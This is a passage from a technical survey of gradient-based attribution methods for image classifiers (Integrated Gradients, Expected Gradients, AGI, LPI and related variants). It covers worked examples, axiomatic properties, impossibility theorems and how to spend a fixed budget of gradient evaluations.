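for one class, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and gives the remaining probability, $1 - F$, to a second class. The input is $(1, 0)$, a bright pixel beside a dark one, and its output is 1. Both pixels matter, because the output drops to 0 if the bright pixel turns black or the dark one turns white.

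### Two pixels, worked by hand

The gradient is $1 - x_2$ for the bright pixel and $-x_1$ for the dark one. From a reference $(u, v)$, the line to the input runs through the points $(u + \alpha(1-u),\ (1-\alpha)v)$. Along this line, the two gradients average $1 - v/2$ and $-(1+u)/2$. Multiplying them by the pixel differences, $1-u$ and $-v$, gives the scores

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1-u)\Big(1 - \frac v2\Big), \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \frac{v(1+u)}{2}$$

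The attributions sum to $1 - u(1-v)$, which equals $F(1,0) - F(u,v)$, as completeness requires. A black reference produces attributions of $(1, 0)$ and a white one $(0, 1)$, so each assigns zero to the pixel that matches it.

Under uniform noise, $u$ and $v$ are independent and each average 1/2. The expected scores are $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac38$ for the bright pixel and $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac32 = \tfrac38$ for the dark one. Their sum is 3/4, which is the correct total because the average output on the noise images is 1/4.

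Suppose the training set contains only all-black and all-white images. If half are black, EG's scores are the average of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which is $(0.5, 0.5)$. If nine in ten are black, the scores are $(0.9, 0.1)$. Both pairs sum to 1 because $F$ is 0 on every training image. The dark pixel's score falls from 0.5 to 0.1 although the classifier and the input are the same.

The average training image doesn't determine the scores either. The evenly split training set and uniform noise both average to mid-grey, but the training set gives each pixel a score of 1/2 and the noise gives each 3/8. The scores differ because the two pixels always match in the training images but vary independently in the noise.

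If we ignore the limits on pixel values, Gaussian references centred on the input have $u = 1 + \varepsilon_1$ and $v = \varepsilon_2$. The scores are $-\varepsilon_1(1 - \varepsilon_2/2)$ and $\varepsilon_2(1 + \varepsilon_1/2)$, and both average to zero. This cancellation, derived in the section on random noise, is exact here because $F$ has no curvature in either pixel alone. The average output on the noisy references is 1, the same as at the input, so completeness also requires the average scores to sum to zero.

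Squaring each map before averaging gives both pixels a value of $\sigma^2(1 + \sigma^2/4)$, or 0.0404 for $\sigma = 0.2$. Squaring only the gradients inside the integral still gives $(0, 0)$.

Adding the noise to the input and keeping a black reference gives very different numbers. For a noisy input $(a, b)$, the scores are $a(1 - b/2)$ and $-ab/2$, which average 1 and 0. Their squares average $1.04 \times 1.01 = 1.0504$ and $1.04 \times 0.04/4 = 0.0104$.

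AGI attacks towards the second class, whose gradient is $-(1-x_2)$ for the bright pixel and $x_1$ for the dark one. With a step size of 0.05, each step darkens the bright pixel by 0.05 and brightens the dark one by 0.05. After $k$ steps, the output is $(1 - 0.05k)^2$. This is 0.5625 after five steps and 0.49 after six, when the prediction flips. Each pixel's score is

$$0.05 \times (1 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.75) = 0.2625$$

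The total is 0.525, while the output fell by 0.51. The excess of 0.015 is step error, as in the whale example.

| Method | Bright pixel | Dark pixel | Sum | Total required by completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black reference | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| IG, white reference | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IG-Uniform | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| EG, half the images black | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| EG, nine in ten black | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
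| IG-SG, noisy reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy reference, squared maps | 0.0404 | 0.0404 | 0.0808 | 0 |
| IG-SG, noisy input, black reference | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy input, squared maps | 1.0504 | 0.0104 | 1.0608 | 1 |
| AGI | 0.2625 | 0.2625 | 0.525 | 0.51 |

Every signed map without squaring has the correct total, apart from AGI's small step error, but the dark pixel's score ranges from 0 to 1 across these maps. Completeness is therefore useful for checking the arithmetic but is a weak guide to which pixels matter.

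### Five properties and who keeps them

Researchers usually ask for more than completeness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state four other common properties, which for images amount to the following:

- **Dummy:** a pixel that never affects the class score gets a score of zero.
- **Linearity:** the map of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their maps.
- **Symmetry:** two pixels get equal scores if swapping them never changes the class score and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference.
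- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same map, whatever their internal structure.

IG with one reference has all five properties. The table below shows which of them the other methods keep, based on expected scores for methods that sample. For methods with random references, symmetry means that the two pixels get equal scores if they have equal values in the input.

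| Method | Completeness | Dummy | Linearity | Symmetry | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG-Uniform | Yes, against the mean output on noise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IG-SG, noisy reference | Yes, against the mean output on noisy copies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IG-SG, noisy input | Yes, for the mean output on noisy copies | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reference has equal values at both pixels | Yes |
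| IG-SQ | No | Yes | No: doubling the output quadruples the scores | As for IG-SG | Yes |
| EG | Yes, against the mean output on training images | Yes | Yes | No: the two pixels may differ in the training images | Yes, with the same training images |
| AGI | For each attack, apart from step error | Yes | No: the path depends on the model | No: the false class may treat the two pixels differently | Yes, if the outputs for all classes match |

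Every method keeps the dummy property because each multiplies by the gradient of the class score. For a pixel that doesn't affect the class score, this gradient is zero at every image, so the pixel's attribution is zero even when a method squares values or removes their signs.

Averaging over references preserves completeness because the averaged scores add up to the average of the per-reference sums. For IG-Uniform, completeness holds even with the ten or so references that a program actually draws, if it uses enough interpolation points. EG takes only one gradient per reference, so its sum is right only on average. In the two-pixel example, take the reference $(0, 1)$, where the output is 0. A random position $\alpha$ on the line gives each pixel a score of $\alpha$, so the sum can be anything from 0 to 2, while completeness requires 1. Averaging 50 such draws would typically leave an error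 of about 0.08. A user who finds a gap in one EG map therefore can't tell whether the program has a bug or needs more draws.

Absolute maps lose completeness too. The sum of the absolute scores is at least as large as the change in output, and larger whenever the map contains both signs. For the scores −0.5 and 1.5 from the earlier $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example, the absolute sum is 2, although the output rose by 1. Re-calibration, which discards some gradient terms, also loses completeness.

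Linearity matters most for ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. With IG and a fixed reference, a user can average the maps of the separate networks to get the map of the ensemble. This doesn't work with AGI. For example, if a one-pixel model outputs $x$ and the input is 1, the attack darkens the pixel until the two classes tie at 0.5, so the pixel scores 0.5. A second model that always outputs 1 has zero gradient, so its pixel scores 0. Linearity would give the average of the two models a score of 0.25. But the average model outputs $(1 + x)/2$, which reaches 0.5 only when the pixel is fully black, and the pixel scores 0.5 along that longer path.

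Any method that uses the model to select or weight its references loses linearity. This includes Local Path Integration and Weighted Integrated Gradients, although both still integrate along straight lines.

EG's loss of symmetry is easier to defend. Suppose the output is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ and both pixels of the input are white (1), but in the training images the first pixel, usually sky, averages 0.9 and the second, usually ground, averages 0.2. The scores are then 0.05 and 0.4. They differ even though the classifier treats the two pixels identically, because EG measures the departure from what is usual, and white is more unusual for ground than for sky.

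AGI loses symmetry for a less appealing reason, its sampling of the false classes. Suppose there are three classes, where the true class has probability $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ and the false classes have probabilities $(1 - x_1)/2$ and $(1 - x_2)/2$. From a white input, the attack on the first false class changes only the first pixel, which gets the whole score. Adding the map for the second false class restores the balance, so in this example the loss comes entirely from the sampling. With 20 of ImageNet's 999 false classes sampled, some imbalance will usually remain.

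Pan and colleagues also claim that AGI has sensitivity, the property that plain gradients violate. For IG, sensitivity follows from completeness. If only one pixel differs from the reference, all the others score zero, so that pixel must account for the whole change in output. Completeness alone doesn't prove sensitivity for AGI, because other pixels may change along its curved path and then return to their starting values, and their scores could account for the whole change in output.

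### What makes IG unique

Sundararajan and colleagues presented IG as the only method that satisfies a set of such properties. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives counterexamples to part of their argument, and Lerma and Lucas found others. For example, a method can follow the straight-line path whenever the symmetry property applies and a different path otherwise. This method satisfies symmetry but is not IG.

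Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved a version of the result with additional assumptions. One is non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no pixel gets a negative score if the output never falls as pixels move from their reference values to their input values. For smooth models, the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity are averages of integrals along paths where no pixel reverses direction. The Shapley value is one such average, over $n!$ paths for $n$ pixels.

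Other assumptions then single out the straight line:

| Methods considered | Assumptions that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Single paths on which no pixel reverses | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a reference | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
| All methods with a reference | Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity, with non-decreasing positivity added for ReLU networks |
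| All methods with a reference, for smooth models | A fixed rule for dividing products, and continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance means that changing the input's units, such as storing pixels as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, doesn't change the scores. AGI doesn't have this property in general, because it moves every colour channel by 0.05 in whatever units the network uses. The effect is probably small on ImageNet networks, whose usual scaling is almost the same for red, green and blue.

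Proportionality requires each input's score to be proportional to its value when the reference is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. For a photograph with a black reference, bright pixels must then score higher than dark ones. The rule comes from sharing the return on an investment according to how much money each person put in, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks more sensible there than in machine learning.

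Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one pixel's gradient is at least as large as another's everywhere between reference and input, its score per unit of change is at least as large too. The formal version also gives a score of zero to any pixel that equals its reference, which is why IG with a black reference misses the black flank of a killer whale. Anyone who considers this a flaw, as image researchers do, has reason to doubt one of the assumptions that make IG unique.

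The rule for products explains the halves in the two-pixel example. Write $a = 1-u$ and $b = -v$ for the differences between input and reference. The change in output is then

$$F(1, 0) - F(u, v) = (1-v)\,a \;-\; u\,b \;-\; ab$$

The term in $a$ belongs to the bright pixel and the term in $b$ to the dark one. IG divides the product $ab$ equally between the two pixels, which reproduces the formulas above. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020) uses a Taylor expansion around the input to derive the same equal split for all second-order interactions.

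When a product contains powers of its inputs, IG divides the total among the inputs in proportion to their exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the example $a^{100}b$, where IG gives 100/101 of the total to $a$ and the Shapley value gives each input half. They find the IG division more equitable because $a$ enters the product 100 times, but this is a judgment about fairness, and someone who judged differently would prefer a different method.

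The uniqueness results hold for one reference at a time and don't restrict the distribution of references. Someone who accepts every assumption in the table can choose uniform noise, training images or anything else, so the theorems give no reason to prefer IG-Uniform to EG. They don't support AGI, because in Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's definition a path depends only on its two endpoints, whereas AGI's path depends on the network.

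Random references have the small technical benefit of avoiding cases where IG is undefined. In the earlier example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, IG with a black reference is undefined because the line from the reference to the input runs along a crease, where the gradient doesn't exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the points where a ReLU network lacks a gradient take up no volume, so a line from a random noise image has zero probability of running along a crease. With uniform noise, each pixel in the example gets 1/6. The total, 1/3, equals the output at the input (1) minus the average output on the noise (2/3).

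### Weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider weak dependence on the input, a property that conflicts with completeness. A map has this property if it is the same for every image within a given linear region of a ReLU network, so that it depends only on the weights and constant of that region's linear function. Plain gradients have this property.

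Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that Yang and colleagues use again to motivate Local Path Integration (LPI):

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if } x_1, x_2 \le 1 \\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_1, x_2 > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the reference $(0, 0)$, the line to $(1.5, 1.5)$ spends two thirds of its length in the lower zone, where the gradient is $(1, 3)$, and one third in the upper zone, where it is $(3, 1)$. The scores are

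$$1.5\left(\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times 3\right) = 2.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.5\left(\tfrac23 \times 3 + \tfrac13 \times 1\right) = 3.5$$

Only a quarter of the line to $(4, 4)$ lies in the lower zone, and the first pixel scores 10 and the second 6. Both inputs lie in the upper zone, where the first pixel has three times the weight of the second, but IG ranks the second pixel higher at $(1.5, 1.5)$ and the first higher at $(4, 4)$. Yang's group calls this misleading.

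The function represents a network poorly because its output jumps to 0 when only one input exceeds 1, whereas the output of a ReLU network is continuous. IG also isn't complete for this function away from the diagonal. At $(4, 2)$ the scores are 7 and 2.5, which sum to 9.5, while the output is 14.

A continuous function with the same values in both zones is easy to write down:

$$x_1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \;+\; 3x_2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

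IG gives the same scores for this function at both inputs, and now they make sense. The function is the sum of a part that depends only on $x_1$ and a part that depends only on $x_2$, and each score is the value of the corresponding part. At $(4, 4)$, the first pixel has contributed 10 and the second 6. Any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy must give these scores. They measure how much each pixel contributed to the change in output from the reference, whereas the weights $(3, 1)$ measure the effect of a further small change, so the reversal is a mistake only if the user wanted the weights.

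Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no map can in general have both completeness and weak dependence, because a linear function of $D$ pixels has $D$ weights and a constant, but a map has only $D$ scores. They satisfy both properties by also scoring the biases, the constants inside the network's neurons. For the continuous function, both inputs then get the gradient $(3, 1)$ and bias scores of −2 and 2. At $(4, 4)$, the gradient times the input gives $12 + 4$, the bias scores cancel, and the total equals the output, 16.

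However, this solution's full set of scores isn't implementation invariant, because two networks can compute the same function with their biases in different neurons. FullGrad, the picture that Srinivas and Fleuret draw from these scores, takes absolute values and rescales them, so it no longer adds up to the output.

### Do local references cure the problem?

Yang and colleagues argue that path methods can have weak dependence if the reference lies in the same linear zone as the input. In their proof, they say the difference $x - x'$ "can be omitted" because both images are in that zone. This leaves the gradient, which has weak dependence.

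The difference $x_i - x'_i$ can't be omitted. Within a zone, the gradient is the constant $w_i$, but IG equals $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which still depends on the input. The table shows the scores for three inputs in the upper zone of the example, which also contains the reference $(1.2, 1.2)$.

| Input | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| (4, 4) | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| (1.5, 4) | 0.9 | 2.8 |

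The ratio is 3 to 1 for the first two inputs only because the two pixels in each input are equally far from the reference. For $(1.5, 4)$ the order reverses, which is the kind of result the local reference was supposed to prevent.

The argument does work if the reference moves with the input at a fixed distance. With the references $(1.4, 1.4)$ for $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(3.9, 3.9)$ for $(4, 4)$, the scores are 0.3 and 0.1 for both inputs, which matches the example from Yang's group. Deng and colleagues considered such references for another purpose, to stop bright pixels from outscoring dark ones just because they are further from black. They point out that such a shift usually doesn't change the output. In the example, the scores account for only 0.4 of outputs of 6 and 16, so they leave nearly all of each prediction unexplained.

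LPI uses the same set of references for every image in a neighbourhood. If these all lay in the input's linear zone, LPI would give zero attribution to any pixel that matches the average reference, as averaging does for any linear classifier. IG has the same blindness to pixels that match its single reference.

The condition is also far from being met in practice. A deep ReLU network has far more linear zones than LPI has neighbourhoods, and two different photographs will almost never share a zone. Yang's group acknowledges that these zones are hard to find and offers the clusters as an approximation. LPI may still produce useful maps, but the lemma doesn't explain why.

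Of the maps in the two-pixel table, the squared maps with noisy references come closest to weak dependence. If the noise is small enough to stay within a zone, each pixel scores $\sigma^2 w_i^2$, which depends only on its weight. This map isn't complete, as we would expect from Srinivas and Fleuret's result.

### Why completeness and linearity can mislead

Bilodeau and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that using the scores of any complete and linear method to infer how a model behaves can be no better than random guessing. The result requires only a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. It covers IG and SHAP. The paper's definitions include IG averaged over a distribution of references, so the result also covers the signed maps of IG-Uniform and EG.

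Two one-pixel models show how this can happen. Model A outputs $x$. Model B outputs 0 up to $x = 0.25$, rises steadily to 1 at $x = 0.5$, and then falls steadily to 0.5 at $x = 1$. Both models output 0.75 at the input $x = 0.75$, and both average 0.5 over uniform noise references. By completeness, the pixel therefore gets the same score in both models, $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$.

Brightening the pixel would raise model A's output and lower model B's. A user who tries to predict this effect from the score sees 0.25 for both models, so they have to give the same answer for both and will be wrong about one. More interpolation points or references wouldn't help, since 0.25 is already the exact score.

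For methods that satisfy linearity and dummy, the problem extends to images of any size. If the output is a sum of separate functions of the pixels, each pixel's score must equal its own function's value minus that function's average over the references. Replacing a function like A with one like B then changes no score in the map. Bilodeau and colleagues add that complete and linear methods cannot satisfy weak dependence, even approximately. The two models make this plausible because their slopes at the input are opposite but their scores are identical.

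Methods that lack one of the two properties fall outside the theorems, but this is no recommendation. Here are the scores that the methods give the two models, with a noise scale of $\sigma = 0.05$ for the Gaussian references:

| Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| IG, black reference | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| IG-Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| IG-SG, noisy reference | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy reference, squared maps | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
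| AGI, exact integral | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | −1 |

AGI darkens the pixel in model A and brightens it in model B. In both cases the output falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and AGI attributes the change to the pixel. Squaring removes the sign, which is the only difference between the two slopes. Only the plain gradient distinguishes the two models, but it has the saturation problem that led to IG.

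IG may still reveal the direction in practice, because the theorems concern only the worst case and nobody trains a network to resemble model B. If a model's output always rises or always falls between the reference and the input, the sign of the pixel's difference and the sign of its score together reveal the direction. The unstable gradients that Smilkov's group found suggest that image classifiers don't behave so regularly, at least at the scale of tiny changes. How often the worst case occurs in trained classifiers is an empirical question.

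IG's scores divide up the difference between two outputs, and for models A and B they do so correctly. IG was never meant to predict the effect of brightening a pixel. But people often use an attribution map to learn how the output would change if part of the image were different, and completeness doesn't guarantee that the scores show this.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and testing it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For models A and B, a single forward pass with a slightly brighter pixel is enough. A photograph has too many combinations of pixels to try them all, so this works best when the user already has a particular part of the image in mind.

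## How should a fixed number of gradient evaluations be spent?

A computed map can differ from the exact one because the program takes too few steps along each path or uses too few references. Each step takes a gradient evaluation, so with a fixed number of evaluations, using more references means taking fewer steps for each. If the program picks positions on the line at random, the best split is one step per reference, as in EG.

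### Why one random step per reference is best

Suppose the program draws a reference $x'$ and a random point on the line from $x'$ to the input $x$. The gradient at that point contributes $h$ to the score of pixel $i$, where $h$ is $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the gradient's $i$-th component. The value of $h$ varies because the exact IG score differs between references, with variance $V_{\text{ref}}$, and because the gradient changes along each line, which adds a variance of $V_{\text{step}}$ on average.

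With one reference and $k$ random steps, averaging the steps reduces only the second part, so the variance is $V_{\text{ref}} + V_{\text{step}}/k$. Averaging over $m$ independent references divides everything by $m$:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{V_{\text{ref}}}{m} + \frac{V_{\text{step}}}{mk}$$

A budget of $B$ gradient evaluations allows $m = B/k$ references, so

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{k\,V_{\text{ref}} + V_{\text{step}}}{B}$$

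The variance is smallest at $k = 1$. Each new reference comes with a new random position, so it reduces both errors, whereas another step on the same line reduces only one. For $V_{\text{ref}} = 4$, $V_{\text{step}} = 1$ and $B = 50$, the variance is 0.10 with 50 references and one step each, and 0.42 with 10 references and five steps each. Reaching 0.10 with five steps per reference would take 210 gradient evaluations.

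The two variances differ from pixel to pixel, but $k = 1$ is best for every pixel. This follows if obtaining a reference takes no time. If it takes as long as $c$ gradient evaluations, a second step on the same line becomes worthwhile once $c$ exceeds $2V_{\text{ref}}/V_{\text{step}}$, which is 8 in this example. Noise images and stored photographs normally take far less time than that to obtain.

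### Evenly spaced steps and AGI

The rule is different for evenly spaced steps, because their error along each line is systematic and doesn't average out over more references. The toy function $\min(x, 1)$ shows the effect. As in the EG example, the input is 2, the references are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and the exact score is 0.25, which gives a $V_{\text{ref}}$ of about 0.10 and a $V_{\text{step}}$ of 0.25. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for 50 gradient evaluations.

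| References × steps | Positions on the line | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 1 | Random | 0.08 |
| 50 × 1 | Random, with each reference using a different fiftieth of the line | 0.07 |
| 50 × 1 | Always the midpoint | 0.25 |
| 10 × 5 | Random | 0.12 |
| 10 × 5 | Evenly spaced, as in the usual sum for IG | 0.11 |
| 10 × 5 | Midpoints of five equal segments | 0.10 |
| 1 × 50 | Random | 0.33 |

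The midpoint between the input and any of these references lies on the flat part of the function, so the score in the third row is zero no matter how many references the program draws. Using one step per reference works only if the step's position varies.

The method in the second row improves on EG with little extra computation. It keeps one gradient per reference but spreads the positions over the whole line, so no part of the line goes unsampled by chance.

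The variance formula also doesn't cover the squared maps that Hooker's group used. Squaring a map turns its random error into a positive addition to the score, and this addition grows when each map uses fewer steps. Changing $k$ would therefore affect what the map measures as well as its precision.

AGI can't sample single steps because each step starts from the image that the previous step produced, so the program has to compute a path in order. Using fewer steps means a shorter path or larger jumps, and either can change the adversarial example that serves as the reference. Computing steps in order also limits speed on a graphics processor. The processor can evaluate 50 independent EG draws as one batch, but for AGI it can batch the false classes and not the steps of one attack.

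### The budgets in published comparisons

In their comparison of all five methods, Yang and colleagues cut the budget from 50 backward passes to 30 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are much smaller than ImageNet's. Yang and colleagues allowed 20 in the earlier study that introduced Local Path Integration (LPI). The table shows how the two studies divided these budgets, along with settings from other work on the same methods.

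| Method | Five-method comparison, ImageNet | LPI study, ImageNet | Settings elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1 × 50 | 1 × 20 | 1 × 20 to 300 (Sundararajan and colleagues) |
| IG-Uniform, IG-SG, IG-SQ | 10 × 5 | Not tested | 15 × 25 for IG-SG and IG-SQ (Hooker and colleagues) |
| EG | 50 × 1 | 20 × 1 | 200 × 1 (Erion and colleagues) |
| LPI | Not tested | 20 × 1 | – |
| AGI | 5 × 10 | 1 × 20 | 20 × 20 (Pan and colleagues) |

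The count of 50 for AGI equals its number of steps, 5 × 10. But the algorithm that Pan and colleagues published needs two gradients per step. If Yang's group ran that algorithm, AGI could use up to 100 backward passes, twice as many as the other methods. In the LPI study, it could use 40 instead of 20. The five-method paper doesn't explain how the gradients were counted, so only the released code could show how many AGI used.

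The actual number also varies from image to image, since an attack that succeeds early uses less than the full budget.

Even counting two backward passes per step, both studies gave AGI much less computation than the AGI paper did. That paper used 20 classes with up to 20 steps each, or up to 800 backward passes. The single false class in the LPI study is probably the greater handicap, since AGI's insertion scores in the original paper rose with the number of classes sampled.

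Equal budgets don't make the other comparisons entirely fair either. In the five-method comparison, EG and IG-Uniform differ both in where their references come from and in how they divide the 50 gradients, so the division could account for part of any gap between them. IG-Uniform could instead use 50 noise images with one random step each.

For IG-SG with noisy references, the random error depends heavily on how the budget is split between references and steps. In the earlier example with ten references, a pixel's random error was about four times its expected score. With the same budget, fifty references with one random step each would reduce the error to about twice the score, but the map would still be unreliable.

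### What a larger budget buys

Yang and colleagues varied the number of gradients for LPI, EG and other path methods on ResNet-34, and scored the maps with DiffID. LPI scored best at every budget, and with 5 gradients it beat EG with 20. EG improved with more gradients, which they attribute to a greater chance of drawing training images that resemble the input.

A simpler explanation is that more draws make any sampled map less noisy, whether or not the new references resemble the input. LPI also has an advantage unrelated to similarity. It uses the same typical images for every input in a neighbourhood, so chance doesn't affect which references it gets. With equally weighted references, only the $V_{\text{step}}$ part of the random error remains.

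With the variances from the first example, EG's variance after 20 draws is $5/20 = 0.25$, and LPI's with 5 references is $1/5 = 0.20$. So LPI would be less noisy even if its references were no better than EG's. Five images may represent a neighbourhood badly, but that error is the same in every run. Running LPI with a single neighbourhood for the whole training set would help separate the two explanations, because it keeps the fixed references but drops the similarity.

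LPI's budget also excludes its preparation, which takes a forward pass for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training images. This omission was reasonable in the study, where 20 gradients for each of 50,000 test images come to a million gradient evaluations. But for someone explaining a hundred photographs, the preparation would take most of the computing time.

In a separate test on 1,000 photographs, Yang and colleagues increased the number of references for a re-calibrated IG-Uniform while keeping five steps per reference. The scores rose on both VGG-16 and ResNet-34. This fits the formula, but the total budget rose too, so the test doesn't show which split is best. Goh's results for SmoothTaylor are more suggestive, since one gradient per reference did slightly better than 50 while using a tenth as many gradient evaluations in total.

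### The cost during training

The budget matters most when a program computes attributions at every training step. Erion's group used one EG draw per image during training. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) tested the quality of such a map on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They blurred pixels in order of their positive attributions, starting with the lowest, and measured how much of the class logit remained. IG with 128 steps scored 7.57, EG with one draw 4.92 and a random ranking 3.68. One draw thus achieves about a third of converged IG's improvement over a random ranking.

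Their own remedy changes the network. If a ReLU network has no biases, halving the brightness of an image halves every logit. In general, $S_c(\alpha x) = \alpha S_c(x)$ for positive $\alpha$, so the gradient is the same at every point on the line from a black image to the input. The average gradient is then just the gradient at the input, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, 0) = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

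A single gradient evaluation gives the exact IG score because $V_{\text{step}}$ is zero along this line. Removing the biases lowered top-five accuracy on ImageNet only slightly, from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16 and from 92.56% to 91.12% for ResNet-50.

Hesse and colleagues then timed training with each kind of attribution, for ResNet-50 on one A100 graphics processor with two images per batch.

| Attribution used in training | Time per iteration | Memory |
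|---|---|---|
| EG, 32 references | 1.12 s | 14.57 GB |
| One gradient, network without biases | 0.0086 s | 4.21 GB |

At these speeds, one pass through ImageNet would take nearly eight days with EG and about an hour and a half with the single gradient. EG takes 130 times as long, which is more than the 32 extra references would account for. The rest of the difference may come from how the program loads and stores the references, but the timings don't show this.

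The choice of 32 references comes from an experiment on medical survey records, not images. In that experiment, EG needed about 32 references for the trained model to match the accuracy obtained with the single gradient, and more references improved accuracy slightly. Image classifiers might need more or fewer. With one draw per image, which Erion's group used in training, EG would need far fewer gradient evaluations than the table implies.

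The faster method compares the image only with black, so black pixels again get zero attribution. It also cannot explain an existing classifier that has bias terms, because removing them means training a new network.

### Where to put the steps

Placing steps better can reduce the number a path needs. Evenly spaced steps waste gradient evaluations where the output barely changes, as between 1 and 2 on the path from 0 to 2 for $\min(x, 1)$. The saturation that Sturmfels's group found in Inception V4 has the same effect.

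A program can look for such stretches with forward passes, which take less computation than gradients. For $\min(x, 1)$, the outputs at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 are 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, so all the change lies in the first half. Five gradients placed there give the exact score of 1, whereas five spread over the whole line gave 0.8. The program must weight each gradient by the length of line it represents, or the extra steps will inflate the score.

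However, the gradients can be nonzero even where the output is flat. For $x_1 - x_2$ on the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the output never changes, yet the scores are 1 and −1. Some steps should therefore go to the flat stretches too.

Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, found a clear case of wasted steps in BlurIG, a variant of IG that starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. The image barely changes until about the last tenth of the path. They also tested how many steps plain IG needs, alone and with Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), a 2023 modification. IDGI divides the change in output over each step, $d$, among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients $g_i^2$:

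$$\text{contribution of one step to pixel } i = \frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\; d$$

The table gives their insertion scores (higher is better) on Inception V3 with a black reference. The values for 8 steps are calculated from the differences they report.

| Steps | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.111 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.135 |
| IG with IDGI | 0.195 | 0.382 | 0.409 | 0.419 |

Plain IG gains little after 32 steps, but its attribution scores may not have converged by then, because their ranking can stabilize first. Hesse and colleagues compared the scores with those from 300 steps and found that on AlexNet they needed about 128 steps to converge.

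Singhi and Kumari's runs with 128 steps took about nine hours per method and network on a single V100 GPU. They used roughly 35,000 photographs, so each image took about 0.9 seconds and each gradient about 7 milliseconds. At that rate, 50 gradients would take about a third of a second per image.

### Checking a map

For methods with evenly spaced steps, the first check is the completeness gap, which takes only two extra forward passes for one reference. With several references, checking each one separately is better because gaps of opposite sign can cancel in the average.

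A small gap doesn't prove that the map is accurate, because errors at different pixels can also cancel. The check is useless for IDGI because its contributions at each step sum to $d$ by construction. The gap is therefore zero even with 8 steps, when the insertion score is less than half its value at 128 steps.

EG needs a different version of the check because its sum varies by chance. For each draw, the program can subtract $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$ for that draw's reference from the sum of the pixel contributions. In a correct program, these differences have an expected value of zero. If their mean over 50 draws is more than about three standard errors from zero, the program probably has a bug, such as taking the gradient of the logit but comparing probabilities. In the two-pixel example with the reference $(0, 1)$, the standard error is 0.08, so a mean of 0.3 would suggest a bug, while a mean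 of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

Repeated runs show whether the pixel scores themselves are stable. The simplest method is to split the budget in half, compute two signed maps with different random seeds, and find the correlation $\rho$ between them across pixels. If their errors are independent, the average of the two maps should correlate with another map of the full budget at about

$$\frac{2\rho}{1 + \rho}$$

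If two maps of 25 draws each correlate at 0.5, maps of 50 draws each should correlate at about 0.67, and a correlation of 0.9 would take about 225 draws per map. The maps should be signed because taking absolute values can inflate the correlation. A pixel whose score varies a lot between draws tends to have a large absolute score in both maps, even if its exact score is zero.

Singhi and Kumari tested another kind of stability by comparing an image's maps before and after JPEG compression. IDGI greatly reduced the squared difference between the two maps. But squared differences depend on the size of the scores, and Singhi and Kumari don't report rescaling the maps to a common scale, so part of the reduction may come from smaller scores. Compression also changes the input, so even an exact method could give two different maps, and isolating the sampling error requires repeated runs on the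 same image.

For AGI, selecting new false classes is equivalent to using a new seed. The step error must be checked separately by comparing the total score from each attack with the drop in the class probability. If the two differ by much, a smaller step size will usually bring them closer, but the step limit has to rise in proportion, or more attacks will stop before they reach their target.

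## How are the maps scored, and which method scores best?

None of the five methods scores best on every test. AGI does better than EG on tests that add pixels to a blank image but worse on tests that remove pixels from a photograph. On photographs of flowers, AGI does worse than IG with a black reference.

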